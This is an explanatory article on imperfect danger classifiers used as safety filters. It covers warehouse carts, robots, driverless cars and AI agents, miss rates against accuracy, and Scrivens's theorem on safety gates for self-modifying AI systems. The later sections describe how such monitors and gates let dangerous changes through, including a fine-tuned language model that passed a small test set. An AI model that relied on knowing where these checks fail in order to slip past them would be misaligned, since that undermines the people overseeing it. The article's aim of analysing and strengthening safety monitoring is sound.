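# Imperfect danger classifiers in safety-critical control: how rare misses cause catastrophes, and how to guard against them

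## The danger classifier and its place in a control system

A danger classifier, also called a learned safety predicate, is a trained model that labels a machine's state, or an action the machine is about to take, as safe or dangerous. Engineers build these models into driverless cars, robot arms, warehouse vehicles and software agents that run commands on a computer, because nobody can write down in advance every situation that ends badly. A programmer can write a rule against touching a wall, but it is much harder to write one that identifies, from camera pixels, which ways of lifting an open bag of sweets will spill it. In such cases, engineers usually collect examples, label them and train a model on the labels.

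Such a model will sometimes be wrong. Someone using a photo app can fix a mislabeled picture later, but a control system acts on the label at once, and some actions cannot be undone.

### The control loop and the safety filter

A machine that acts on the world works in a loop. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for robots: sensors measure the robot and its surroundings, a model selects an action, a controller turns the action into motor commands, and new measurements of the result inform the next choice. Each action changes what the machine observes next, so the cases that reach a classifier inside the loop depend partly on the machine's earlier actions.

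A safety filter adds a check between choosing an action and carrying it out, so the control loop becomes observe, propose, check, act. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides the filter into a monitor, which determines whether the proposed action keeps the system safe, a fallback policy, which supplies an alternative, and an intervention scheme, which replaces the proposed action with that alternative. The danger classifier is the monitor, or the core of it. It usually outputs a score, which is turned into a label by a threshold the designer chooses. If the label is "dangerous", the machine carries out a fallback action, such as braking or asking a person.

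Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, ran this loop in a simulator. A planner steered a ball through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block that was visible only in the camera images. Each action was a burst of five pushes. A classifier scored each burst beforehand, and the ball braked instead if the score reached the threshold. Without a filter, the ball hit a wall in 37% of the runs and the block in 11%. With the best of three learned filters, those figures fell to 6% and 1%, and the ball still reached its goal in 72% of the runs where the goal was reachable, the same as without a filter. The other two filters braked so often that the ball reached the goal in only 39% and 32% of those runs. A filter can therefore prevent collisions and still be of little use. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, give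 the extreme case of a robot that stays safe by never moving.

A fallback action must lead to safety from the machine's current state, so the right choice depends on the machine and the situation. Braking is a good fallback for a ball in a maze. A language model's fallback is usually to refuse, but Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Refusal to Recovery* that an AI agent can cause a crash by refusing to steer a car that is nearing an obstacle at high speed. A coding agent can normally stop and ask, because the files will still be there after a short wait.

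### Which states are dangerous

A failure state is one in which the harm has already happened, such as when the cart has hit the shelf or the sweets are on the table. Pandya and colleagues also define failure by outcome, which for their shopping agent is a bank balance below the user's monthly cost of living. A filter that recognised only failure states would always act too late, so it must also recognise unrecoverable states, in which the harm has not happened yet but no available action can prevent it. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

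Take a fleet of automated warehouse carts that run in fixed lanes, so that a cart can brake for an obstacle but cannot steer round it. A cart travels at speed v with a gap d to whatever is in front. Between the sensor reading and the moment the brakes bite there is a delay of 0.2 seconds, in which the cart covers 0.2v metres. The brakes then slow it at 4 m/s². A vehicle that slows at a constant rate a needs v²/2a metres to stop, which here is v²/8. The cart must therefore brake once the gap falls to

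d = 0.2v + v²/8

At 4 m/s the stopping distance is 0.8 m plus 2 m of braking, or 2.8 m. At 2 m/s it is only 0.9 m, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

When the cart is 2.5 m from the obstacle and moving at 4 m/s with its brakes still off, it hasn't touched anything yet. But even if the brake command goes out at this instant, the cart will hit the obstacle about 0.8 seconds later at roughly 1.5 m/s. It is in an unrecoverable state for those 0.8 seconds.

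With exact values of v and d, the formula would be enough and the cart would not need a classifier. In practice, a model has to infer from images whether there is an obstacle, how far away it is, and whether something hanging off a pallet is loose plastic film or a person's arm. The errors arise in these inferences.

The idea goes by several names. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) work through almost the same braking example in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* and call the states beyond the boundary "potential collision states". Roboticists also use the term "inevitable collision states". *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) applies that term to aircraft, for states from which every path the aircraft can fly eventually passes through a forbidden state. All these definitions depend on what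 the machine can do, so a cart that could swerve would have fewer unrecoverable states than one that can only brake.

An action is dangerous if it carries the machine across this same boundary. Mootz and colleagues labelled their training data on this principle, counting an action as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that followed. This is stricter than the definition of an unrecoverable state, since swerving might have prevented a collision in some of the cases where braking failed. But a simulator can check it, because it involves only one fallback, braking, instead of all possible ones.

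A catastrophe is a failure whose harm cannot be undone and that the operator is unwilling to accept even once. A cart that crushes a person against a rack has caused a catastrophe, while one that dents a cardboard box has caused an ordinary failure, because the warehouse can write off the box. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) draws a similar line for a car that is still learning to drive, which may drive too slowly for a while but must never hit a pedestrian.

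### Harms avoidable late and harms decided early

A controller can avoid the cart's danger at the last moment. It can still stop in time as long as the gap is longer than the braking distance, so the classifier never has to look more than a second or two ahead. Saunders and colleagues call harms of this kind "locally avoidable". They had a person watch a program learn Atari games and block its disastrous moves, then trained a classifier to imitate the blocking. They chose only locally avoidable disasters so that the overseer needed no skill at the game. Losing a point at Pong doesn't qualify, because the critical error often comes hundreds of frames before the ball gets past the paddle. Even with these easier disasters, the classifier stopped every one in only two of the three games. In the third, Road Runner, it cut deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

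A robot can make the decisive error before any harm is visible. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) had a simulated robot arm lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking the red ones over. In one recorded sequence, a classifier trained to recognise failure raised the alarm only at step 28, when the red blocks had already fallen. A second model, trained to predict whether any action could still prevent the fall, raised it at step 14, when the blocks had just begun to tip.

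In medicine, the decisive moment can come hours before death. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, searched the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis for "dead-ends", conditions from which a patient will die whatever the doctors do. They estimated that 12% of the treatments given to patients who later died had lowered the chance of survival, some a full day before death. Nobody could rerun those cases with other treatments, so the estimate depends on the model's accuracy.

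Harms that are decided early are harder to classify, mainly because they are harder to label. A person can see in an image that a cart is too close, but when a harm is decided early, the image may look normal. A state is unrecoverable only if nothing the machine could do from then on would prevent the harm. A bad outcome doesn't prove this, because the state may have been fine and the later actions poor. Fatemi and colleagues make this point against training directly on outcomes. Their method estimates the lowest probability of death that any future course of treatment could achieve. At a true dead-end that probability is one, but the estimates contain errors, so the method flags a state once its estimate passes an adjustable threshold, which they set at 0.7 in a small navigation puzzle. To estimate this probability well, a model must represent accurately how the situation develops, including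 from states that look ordinary. The states just before a dead-end are the most important to flag, because they may offer the last chance to act.

### Why accuracy misleads

A classifier makes two kinds of error. A miss is a dangerous case that it labels safe, and a false alarm is a safe case that it labels dangerous. The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that it misses. Accuracy, the most commonly quoted measure, is the share of all cases that it labels correctly. Accuracy is nearly useless for rare dangers, because a classifier that labels every case safe would still be highly accurate.

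Suppose the cart fleet makes 10 million decisions a year and 100 of them are dangerous, meaning they would take a cart past its braking point. The base rate, the share of decisions that are dangerous, is then 1 in 100,000. Compare a classifier that never raises an alarm with one that catches 99 of the 100 dangerous decisions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the safe ones.

| Outcome in one year | Never raises an alarm | Catches 99 of 100 dangers |
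|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, labelled dangerous (caught) | 0 | 99 |
| Dangerous, labelled safe (miss) | 100 | 1 |
| Safe, labelled dangerous (false alarm) | 0 | about 10,000 |
| Safe, labelled safe | 9,999,900 | about 9,989,900 |
| Accuracy | 99.999% | about 99.9% |
| Miss rate | 100% | 1% |

The first classifier is more accurate, even though it detects nothing. The second makes about a hundred times as many errors, but all except one are needless stops, roughly 27 a day across the whole fleet.

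The same reversal occurs between serious models. Nakamura and colleagues tested two monitors on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle. One knew the car's exact position and the other worked from images. The first was right about 98.0% of states and the second about 97.6%. But the shares they report imply that the first labelled 5.0% of the unsafe states safe and the second only 1.4%, so the more accurate monitor had more than three times the miss rate. The fallback policy that came with each monitor also mattered. When the car started from 250 states in which a perfect controller could stay safe, the first monitor's fallback kept it safe from 246 of them and the second's from 240. A filter needs both a good monitor and a good fallback, and they need separate tests.

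The second cart classifier also raises many false alarms. Of its roughly 10,100 alarms a year, only 99 are real, about one in a hundred. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms limit the value of systems that detect computer break-ins, because when real attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. If the fallback is an automatic stop, each false alarm wastes time. If it is a call to a supervisor, the supervisor will find nothing wrong about ninety-nine times out of a hundred and will probably check later alarms less carefully.

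Accuracy also depends on the base rate, so laboratory figures are hard to apply elsewhere. In the maze data of Mootz and colleagues, 16.8% of the actions were hazards because the ball had moved at random. A classifier that never raised an alarm would be 83.2% accurate on that data, an obviously poor result. The same classifier would look nearly perfect at the carts' base rate, because hazards are much rarer there.

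A miss rate does not depend on the base rate in this way, but it is still an average over different kinds of danger. One of the maze filters accepted 1.8% of all hazards, close to the 2% that Mootz and colleagues had aimed for, but it accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. The filter worked from a compressed camera image that had lost the block, so the classifier did well on walls but poorly on the one obstacle that moved from run to run. For the carts, the equivalent would be a low miss rate on shelves and a high one on people.

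### Questions for an assessor

Safety standards for machinery and vehicles treat risk as a combination of how severe a harm is and how probable it is. Hess and colleagues write the probability side as a product: how often hazardous behaviour occurs, how likely it is to lead to a critical event, how likely it is that the system cannot control that event, and how likely severe harm is after that. A danger classifier with a fallback action mainly affects whether the system can keep control, so its miss rate is one input among several. Someone who has to decide whether such a system is safe enough needs answers to these questions, roughly in this order:

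1. What is the harm, which states are unrecoverable, and how long before the harm does the last chance to act pass?
2. What do the training and testing of the classifier guarantee about misses, if they guarantee anything?
3. Given the miss rate, the base rate and the number of decisions, how likely is at least one catastrophe?
4. In accidents that have already happened, what turned a wrong label into an injury, and could the same thing happen here?
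5. Does the controller learn or search in a way that leads it to the very cases the classifier misses?
6. How many dangerous cases does the estimate of the miss rate rest on, and where did they come from?
7. Where is the threshold, how much margin is there beyond it, and what do the two cost in false alarms?
8. What has anyone proved about the system, for which states, and under what model of the machine?
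9. When the classifier is wrong anyway, what limits the damage?

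## Why training and testing cannot guarantee a classifier without misses

Training and testing alone cannot guarantee that a danger classifier has no misses, however much data engineers collect. Some dangers never appear in the data. Engineers train the classifier for low average error, which a rare miss barely affects. Safe and dangerous situations can look the same to the sensors, people can label examples wrongly, and the machine may operate in conditions unlike those in the tests. These problems have different remedies, and more data helps with only some of them.

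### Dangers missing from the data

Suppose the engineers of the cart fleet record 100,000 decisions at random and label each one. One decision in 100,000 is dangerous, so they can expect a single dangerous example. The probability that they get none is

(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.37

More than a third of such data sets would therefore contain no danger. Any particular kind of danger is even rarer. If a tenth of the dangerous decisions involve an arm reaching out from behind a pallet, there is about a 90% chance that 100,000 records contain no such case.

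When a kind of situation is missing from the training data, nobody can tell from the data alone whether it is safe. Two warehouses, one in Leeds and one in Lyon, could be identical except that one situation is harmless in Leeds and injures somebody in Lyon. Until that situation occurs, both warehouses produce the same records, so the same training procedure produces the same classifier. If the classifier labels the situation safe, it has a miss in Lyon, and if it labels it dangerous, it raises a false alarm in Leeds. A classifier could avoid misses in every possible warehouse only by labelling everything new as dangerous. Since no two camera images are exactly alike, every image would count as new and the carts would never move.

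A test set, like a training set, is a finite sample, so it can also miss rare cases. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) point out that without further assumptions, nobody can set a useful limit before testing starts on the chance that the next case brings a new kind of failure, because there could be so many rare kinds that almost every failure is new. They instead calculate a limit from the failures found so far. In tests on recorded coding-agent sessions, they needed about 3,000 sessions on average to bring that limit below 10%.

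*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes road hazards that are numerous but individually very rare, and warns developers not to ignore the risk that remains after deployment. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) say the root cause of the industry's safety problem is the combination of rare critical events and endlessly varied traffic scenes.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, tried to measure how much of what a model meets in use is thinly covered by its data. One of their data sets held 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. The recordings fell into 14 groups when sorted by activity alone, and into 78 when also sorted by sensor tilt and intensity of movement. With even finer sorting, Pal and colleagues estimated that about 95% of what such a sensor meets in use belongs to groups with fewer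 than five examples. That figure depends heavily on the sorting, because dividing the groups further leaves fewer examples in each. A model can also classify recordings correctly in a group for which it has seen few examples.

Whether a classifier will be right about new cases depends largely on whether a pattern connects them to the old ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, contrast spelling, which follows rules, with people's birthdays, which don't. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a language model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after only its first stage of training. They derive this from the errors of a yes-or-no classifier that sorts valid statements from invalid ones, so the argument is relevant to danger classifiers too. The braking distance of a cart resembles spelling, so a model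 that has learned it at 2 and 3 m/s will probably be right at 2.5 m/s. Which of the old racks gives way when a cart brushes against it is more like a birthday. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) makes the same distinction for driverless cars, where not every rare case is difficult, even if the developers never saw one like it.

### Average error and worst-case error

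A model can fail to learn even the dangers that appear in its training data, because training adjusts it to lower its average error. If a region makes up one case in 100,000, getting every case in it wrong adds only 0.00001 to the error rate. That would lower a classifier's accuracy from 99.9% to 99.899%. The drop is too small to notice, because the error rate of such a classifier, measured on 100,000 test cases, varies by about 0.0001 through chance alone, which is ten times as much.

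The standard theory of machine learning has the same limit. Its central guarantee, called "probably approximately correct", is that a model trained on enough examples will very likely have a low average error on new cases of the same kind. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) notes that this guarantee covers only the average, so a model can be accurate overall and still be badly wrong on rare kinds of input. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) compares the average with the worst case, the largest error on any input. Finding the worst case by brute force would mean testing every input. Even for black-and-white images of only 10 by 10 pixels, there are 2^100 possible inputs, or about 10^30, and testing a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

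Engineers can reduce misses by penalizing them more heavily than false alarms during training. *Learning-based Adaptive Safety-Critical Control With Evolving Unsafe Regions* (2025) reports the results of doing this on 5,792 labelled samples. As the penalty for a miss rose, fewer dangerous samples were labelled safe, and at a penalty of 6.92 none were. False alarms increased as the penalty rose, so the experimenters stopped at 6.92.

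This works for dangers that the data contain, but those 5,792 samples were the training data, so having no misses on them does not mean the classifier will have none on new cases. If a danger has no examples in the data, a higher penalty changes nothing, because there is no training error for it to multiply.

### Identical readings from safe and dangerous situations

Sometimes a sensor reading doesn't contain enough information to tell safe from dangerous. Suppose a cart's camera produces the same image of plastic film hanging off a pallet on 1,000 occasions, and on one of them somebody is standing behind the film. A classifier that works only from the image must give all 1,000 the same label. If it labels them safe, it makes one miss, and if it labels them dangerous, it raises 999 false alarms. More images would give a better estimate of how often somebody is behind the film, but the classifier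 still couldn't tell on which occasions.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* gives the example of a mostly hidden pedestrian whom a model may be unable to learn to detect from one type of sensor. The remedy is to get more information by adding a second sensor, mounting a camera on the ceiling, or slowing the cart until it can see past the film.

Engineers can also create the overlap by compressing the data. In the maze of Mootz and colleagues, compression removed a block from the images, and further training on the compressed images would not have brought it back.

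### Wrong labels

A person who labels images may mistake an arm under plastic film for more film. If all the labellers make this mistake, the classifier learns it, and extra images labelled the same way only reinforce it. Testing won't expose the error if the same people label the test set, because a test compares the classifier's answers with the labels. The classifier could have a miss rate of zero on the test, and the machine that relies on it could still hit people's arms.

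Li and colleagues examine this problem for automated labelling, where a language model decides whether an agent's session contained a failure. A labeller that misses real failures makes the remaining risk look smaller than it is. The researchers correct for this by reliably checking a sample of sessions, but the correction works only if every real failure has some chance of being sampled. Otherwise the labeller could miss one kind of failure indefinitely. Such gaps arise easily, as in their own experiment, where they searched for concrete failures only in the 1,033 of 5,001 sessions that an earlier automatic judge had given a low success score, and counted the rest as free of failures.

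Real outcomes make better labels than opinions when the harm follows immediately, as in a simulated collision, but they are less reliable when the harm is determined well before it occurs, as in the sepsis records.

### Differences between training and use

All the guarantees so far assume that the classifier will face the same mix of cases in use as in its tests. Suppose it is wrong about a situation that makes up one decision in 100,000. In a fleet that makes 10 million decisions a year, that causes 100 errors a year. If the warehouse then takes on a customer whose pallets create that situation once in every 1,000 decisions, the errors rise to 10,000 a year, even though the classifier and its test report haven't changed.

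Li and colleagues can allow for a different mix, but only if the testers know how much more common each task will be in use than in the tests, and if that ratio has an upper limit. Testers who deliberately try some tasks more often than others know the ratio because they chose it, but nobody knows how common each task will be among next year's customers.

A machine's own actions also change the mix of cases it meets. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) bounds the gap between the results a learned model predicts for a policy and the policy's actual results. The bound is the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the training error shrinks. The second is the probability that the machine ever reaches a poorly covered case, meaning one whose frequency under the machine's actions exceeds its frequency in the training data by more than a chosen factor. This probability depends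 on the real environment, and the paper does not claim that it can be estimated from an arbitrary finite data set.

### An impossibility theorem for self-modifying systems

Scrivens (March 2026) makes a stronger claim in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, arguing that under certain conditions no classifier can be both safe enough and useful enough in the long run, regardless of its design or how much data it learns from.

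The setting is an AI system that repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A gate accepts or rejects each change. A full safety test of every change would be too expensive, so the gate works from a short summary of the new parameters. In Scrivens's notation, δ is the miss rate, the share of dangerous changes that the gate accepts, and TPR ("true positive rate") is the share of safe changes that it accepts. The gate must meet two conditions over an endless series of steps:

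- The miss rates of all the steps add up to a finite total. The system then has a chance above zero of never accepting a dangerous change.
- The acceptance rates for safe changes add up to infinity, so the system never stops improving. Without this condition, a gate that rejected everything would pass.

The proof assumes only that safe and dangerous changes overlap in the summaries they produce. Dangerous changes must have some probability of producing every group of summaries that safe changes can produce, and no summary can be too strong a sign of safety.

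1. Let A be the set of summaries that the gate accepts. For each summary x, let L(x) be the number of times likelier x is to come from a safe change than from a dangerous one.
2. The miss rate δ is the probability that a dangerous change falls in A. To get the same probability for safe changes, weight each dangerous change by L. So TPR is the integral of L over A, taken under the distribution of dangerous changes.
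3. Hölder's inequality, a standard limit on the integral of a product, gives for any number α above 1: TPR ≤ (integral of L^α over A)^(1/α) × δ^((α−1)/α).
4. The first factor can only grow if the integral runs over all summaries instead of A alone. It then no longer depends on the gate, and Scrivens calls it C. With β = (α−1)/α, the result is TPR ≤ C·δ^β.

A low miss rate therefore means a low acceptance rate. If the summaries of safe and dangerous changes follow two bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart, α = 3 gives C ≈ 2.7 and β = 2/3. A gate with a miss rate of one in a million can accept at most 0.027% of the safe changes. Requiring several classifiers to agree doesn't help, because together they are just another gate with a smaller set A.

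To keep the total of the miss rates finite, the gate has to become stricter over time. If the miss rate at step n falls like 1/n², the inequality with the same α implies that the acceptance rate falls at least as fast as 1/n^(4/3). The acceptance rates then also have a finite total, so the system almost certainly stops improving at some point. The same reasoning works for any miss rate that falls like 1/n^p with p above 1, provided L is well enough behaved. Scrivens concedes that it fails for some slower schedules, such as 1/(n ln²n), under which a classifier might meet both conditions.

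For a limited number of steps, the theorem gives way to an exact ceiling. The best gate for a given miss rate accepts the summaries with the highest L, and it does best to spread the permitted risk evenly. With N steps, a risk budget B (the sum of all the miss rates) and bell curves Δ standard deviations apart, the acceptance rates add up to at most

N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Take a million steps, a budget of 1 and a separation of 1. Each step may have a miss rate of one in a million, and Φ⁻¹(0.000001) is −4.75. Adding 1 gives −3.75, and Φ(−3.75) is about 0.000087, so the gate accepts at most 87 improvements in a million steps. Scrivens sets this against 500,000 for a different kind of gate, a verifier, which accepts a change only if it can prove the change safe.

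### How far the theorem reaches

The figure of 87 depends almost entirely on the assumed separation. The same formula, with the same million steps and the same budget, gives these ceilings:

| Separation in standard deviations | Most improvements accepted in a million steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | about 2,900 |
| 3 | about 40,000 |
| 4 | about 226,000 |
| 5 | about 597,000 |

At a separation of five, the classifier's figure surpasses the verifier's 500,000. So the theorem describes classifiers whose inputs mix safe and dangerous cases thoroughly, and it gives no reason to expect the same result from a classifier with better inputs.

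The budget also leaves out the base rate. Adding up the miss rates over a million steps gives the expected number of accepted dangerous changes only if every proposal is dangerous. If one proposal in 100,000 is dangerous, as with the carts' decisions, a million steps contain about ten dangerous proposals, and a gate with a 10% miss rate would accept one of them on average. At a separation of one standard deviation, that gate would also accept about 39% of the safe proposals, or 389,000. Accounting for the base rate weakens the figures for a finite number of steps but not the theorem about endless operation, because over enough steps any constant nonzero miss rate lets a dangerous change through.

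### Eighteen classifiers and the ball verifier

Scrivens (2026) tested 18 classifiers as gates in a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*. The main test system was a small neural network with 240 parameters that steered a simulated robot past three round obstacles. Each step proposed a random change to the parameters. Only about 19% of the changes to a safe controller left it safe, so dangerous changes were common in this test.

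None of the classifiers met the two conditions. A small network trained once, on 200 examples, accepted 37% of the dangerous changes and 42% of the safe ones, which is barely better than chance. A version retrained every 50 steps rejected everything after step 42. A deeper network labelled all of its 1,000 training examples correctly, but on new changes its miss rates added up to 52 and its acceptance rates to only 66.

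These classifiers are poor, but their failure is weak evidence for the theorem, because any gate whose miss rate stays above zero fails the first condition, however good it is. In an extra experiment with artificial data, the best classifier accepted 86% of the safe cases and 18.5% of the dangerous ones, and it counted as a failure like the others.

At least 12 of the 18 classifiers received all 240 parameters. The safety test ran the same fixed scenarios every time, so the parameters fully determined whether a controller was safe. For these classifiers, safe and dangerous changes did not overlap, so the theorem doesn't apply. More likely, they failed because even 1,000 examples were too few to learn a complicated boundary in 240 dimensions. One gate that could run the full simulation missed no dangerous changes and still accepted safe ones.

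Scrivens reports measured separations of only 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations between safe and dangerous changes on three other simulated robots. But this measure compares only the averages of the two groups. If every safe change lay inside a ball and every dangerous one outside it, the averages could be the same, but a classifier could still separate the groups perfectly by distance from the centre.

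The verifier that Scrivens proposes uses such a ball. It starts from a controller that has passed a fixed list of test scenarios. The margin m is the smallest distance between the robot's path and an obstacle in any of these scenarios. The Lipschitz constant L (unrelated to the L in the proof) limits how far the path can shift per unit of change in the parameters. A change smaller than r = m/L moves the path by less than m, so the robot cannot reach an obstacle in those scenarios. For the 240-parameter controller, m was 0.326 and L was 44.57, which gives r = 0.0073. The check takes 0.01 milliseconds, while the simulation takes 410. In one run, the verifier accepted all 500 proposals, and none was dangerous.

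The proposals in that run, however, were about 30 times smaller than those the classifiers had to classify. At the classifiers' step size, the ball would have accepted fewer than one change in a million. The comparison of 500,000 with 87 is therefore between a verifier applied to tiny steps, half of which it is assumed to accept, and a classifier applied to a much harder mixture. Every proposal in the run of 500 was safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have done just as well, but with the ball the engineer knows in advance that the accepted changes are safe.

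Like an ordinary classifier, the ball verifier accepts or rejects each change by applying a threshold to a single number, in this case the distance from the starting point. It can avoid misses entirely because the overlap assumption is false for that number. If L is correct, no change at a distance below r is dangerous. The verifier has this advantage because it uses knowledge about the system, m and L, that the trained classifiers did not have.

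If that knowledge is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. Scrivens estimated L for the controller by trying 300 small changes and multiplying the steepest response by 2.5. The companion paper also derives L mathematically for networks of up to 17,408 parameters, but this makes the ball smaller. In one 240-parameter case, its radius fell from 0.026 to 0.002. To travel further, the system can move to the edge of its ball, run the full safety test there and draw a new ball. When this method was tested on a robot arm among obstacles, one run in five accepted 6 dangerous changes in 400 checks.

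The list of test scenarios matters just as much. Scrivens fine-tuned a 7.6-billion-parameter language model under such a gate, with ten hostile prompts as the safety test, and the model passed every time. With 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 tests and no longer counted as safe at the end.

### Assumptions that make a guarantee possible

The part of the impossibility claim that holds is narrower than Scrivens's conclusion that safety gates should rely on verification instead of classification. No training procedure can guarantee the right label for a situation that can occur but is absent from the data, unless something else known about the system settles whether it is dangerous. The procedure can rule out a miss only by treating everything unseen as dangerous. A guarantee of correct labels therefore needs assumptions beyond the data, and some of these are easy to defend.

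For the carts, engineers could assume that a cart which can stop from a certain speed within a certain gap can also stop from any lower speed, or within any larger gap. They then run braking tests at 1, 2, 3 and 4 m/s and label a case safe only if a successful test covers it. A cart travelling at 2.5 m/s is covered by the test at 3 m/s, so the rule requires a gap of 1.73 m, although the cart could stop in 1.28 m. With these four tests, the rule has no misses at any gap or any speed up to 4 m/s, but it makes carts brake early in some cases. The guarantee no longer holds if the floor is wet or the load is heavier than in the tests.

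Learned models can have guarantees of this kind too. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) describes a way to train a neural network that never underestimates a given function, if the function meets certain conditions. A cart that used such a network to predict its braking distance might stop earlier than necessary, but it would never stop too late.

When the danger is simple, a classifier may do very well without any formal guarantee. For example, a classifier blocked every disaster in two of the three Atari games studied by Saunders and colleagues. In such cases, an observed miss rate of zero is decent evidence that the classifier is reliable, especially if engineers understand the pattern it had to learn.

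In a small system, engineers can check every combination of settings instead of training a classifier. A cart controller with 500 lane positions and 8 speed settings has 4,000 combinations. A simulator can run them all, and a table of the results has no misses if the simulator is right. Scrivens accepts that the theorem may not hold for finite systems like this. But to use the table, the cart needs its position, its speed and any obstacles as inputs. In the warehouse these have to come from a camera, and a cart that mistakes an arm for plastic film will look up the wrong entry.

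## Calculating the chance of catastrophe from the miss rate

Engineers can rarely eliminate every miss, so they need to know how much risk the remaining misses add up to. A miss rate is the chance of missing a single dangerous case, but a warehouse operator wants to know the chance of a catastrophe over a year, or over the ten years the carts will be in service.

### From one case to a whole deployment

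Let m be the miss rate and K the number of dangerous situations in the period. The classifier catches any one of them with probability 1 − m. Suppose its errors are independent, so that a miss in one situation makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely. It then catches two in a row with probability (1 − m)², and all K with probability (1 − m)^K. The chance of at least one miss is the remainder:

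P = 1 − (1 − m)^K

The cart fleet meets 100 dangerous situations a year. With a miss rate of 1%, the chance P of at least one miss in a year is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Over ten years, K is 1,000 and P is over 99.9%.

K counts only dangerous situations, so it equals the number of decisions times the base rate. Doubling the fleet doubles K. Moving a footpath away from the cart lanes might halve K. That would lower the risk about as much as halving the miss rate, and it may be much easier.

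When K × m is small, it approximates P well. It is also the average number of misses in the period, and P can never exceed it, whether or not the errors are independent.

To work backwards from a risk budget, the operator chooses an acceptable P and solves for the miss rate:

m = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/K)

| Accepted chance of at least one miss | Required miss rate if the budget covers one year | Required miss rate if it covers ten years |
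|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 950 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If the chance of catastrophe must stay below 1% per year, the miss rate of the carts' classifier is about a hundred times too high. Demonstrating a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would also take tens of thousands of dangerous test cases.

### Misses without harm

Not every miss ends in a catastrophe. A missed danger takes a cart past its braking point, so it hits whatever is in front unless the obstacle moves. But the obstacle may be a cardboard box, or a person who steps aside in time. If q is the probability that a miss ends in catastrophe, each dangerous situation carries a risk of m × q, and the formula becomes

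P = 1 − (1 − mq)^K

If one miss in ten crushes somebody, the fleet's yearly risk at a miss rate of 1% is 9.5% instead of 63%. Over ten years, the risk is 63%. To keep the yearly risk within 1%, the miss rate can now be as high as about 1 in 1,000.

The value of q depends on the surroundings, the speed and how long the error lasts. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes tests with artificial perception errors in a simulated car. The odds of an accident rose to about 8.5 times the baseline when the probability of an error was 50%, and longer-lasting errors also did more damage.

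Operators can learn little about q from a short record of harmless misses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, lists 13 occasions in April and May 2026 when Waymo's driverless cars entered freeway construction zones. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported no collisions or injuries. But even if one such entry in ten caused a collision, the chance that 13 independent entries would all be harmless is 0.9^13, or about 25%.

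A catastrophe can also happen when the classifier is right, for example because the brakes fail. If r is the probability of a catastrophe despite a correct alarm, the risk per dangerous situation is mq + (1 − m)r. With m at 1 in 10,000, q at 0.1 and r at 1 in 10,000, these failures contribute about ten times as much risk as misses, so a better classifier would hardly help. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports a similar result for a model of self-driving cars. Raising the probability of a perception failure from one in a million to one in 10,000 had a negligible effect on safety, because failures after correct detection dominated.

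### Why irreversible harm changes the calculation

The costs of recoverable errors average out over time. If the carts dent about 100 boxes a year at €50 each, the warehouse can budget €5,000 a year for them, and its engineers can study the dents and retrain the classifier. But if a cart kills someone, months without accidents don't make up for the death, and whatever the engineers learn from it comes too late to save that person.

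The operator should therefore look at the chance that no catastrophe has happened yet. Each year multiplies this chance by a number no greater than one, so it can never rise. At a yearly risk of 1%, it is 90% after ten years, 61% after fifty and 37% after a hundred.

Steady improvement limits the total risk only if it is fast enough. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk never exceeds 2%. If it instead falls to a half, then a third, then a quarter of its starting value, and so on, the yearly risks add up to infinity and a catastrophe is eventually certain. For the same reason, the miss rates of Scrivens's gate for self-modifying systems must add up to a finite total.

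Harmless misses give the operator a chance to learn before somebody gets hurt. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release in August 2025 caused Waymo cars to drive on past stopped school buses whose red lights were still flashing. The company traced the first known case to 22 September and finished installing a correction on 17 November, after 12 citations and no collisions. The correction may not have been enough, because The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported in November 2026 that most of the incidents under investigation had occurred after the correction.

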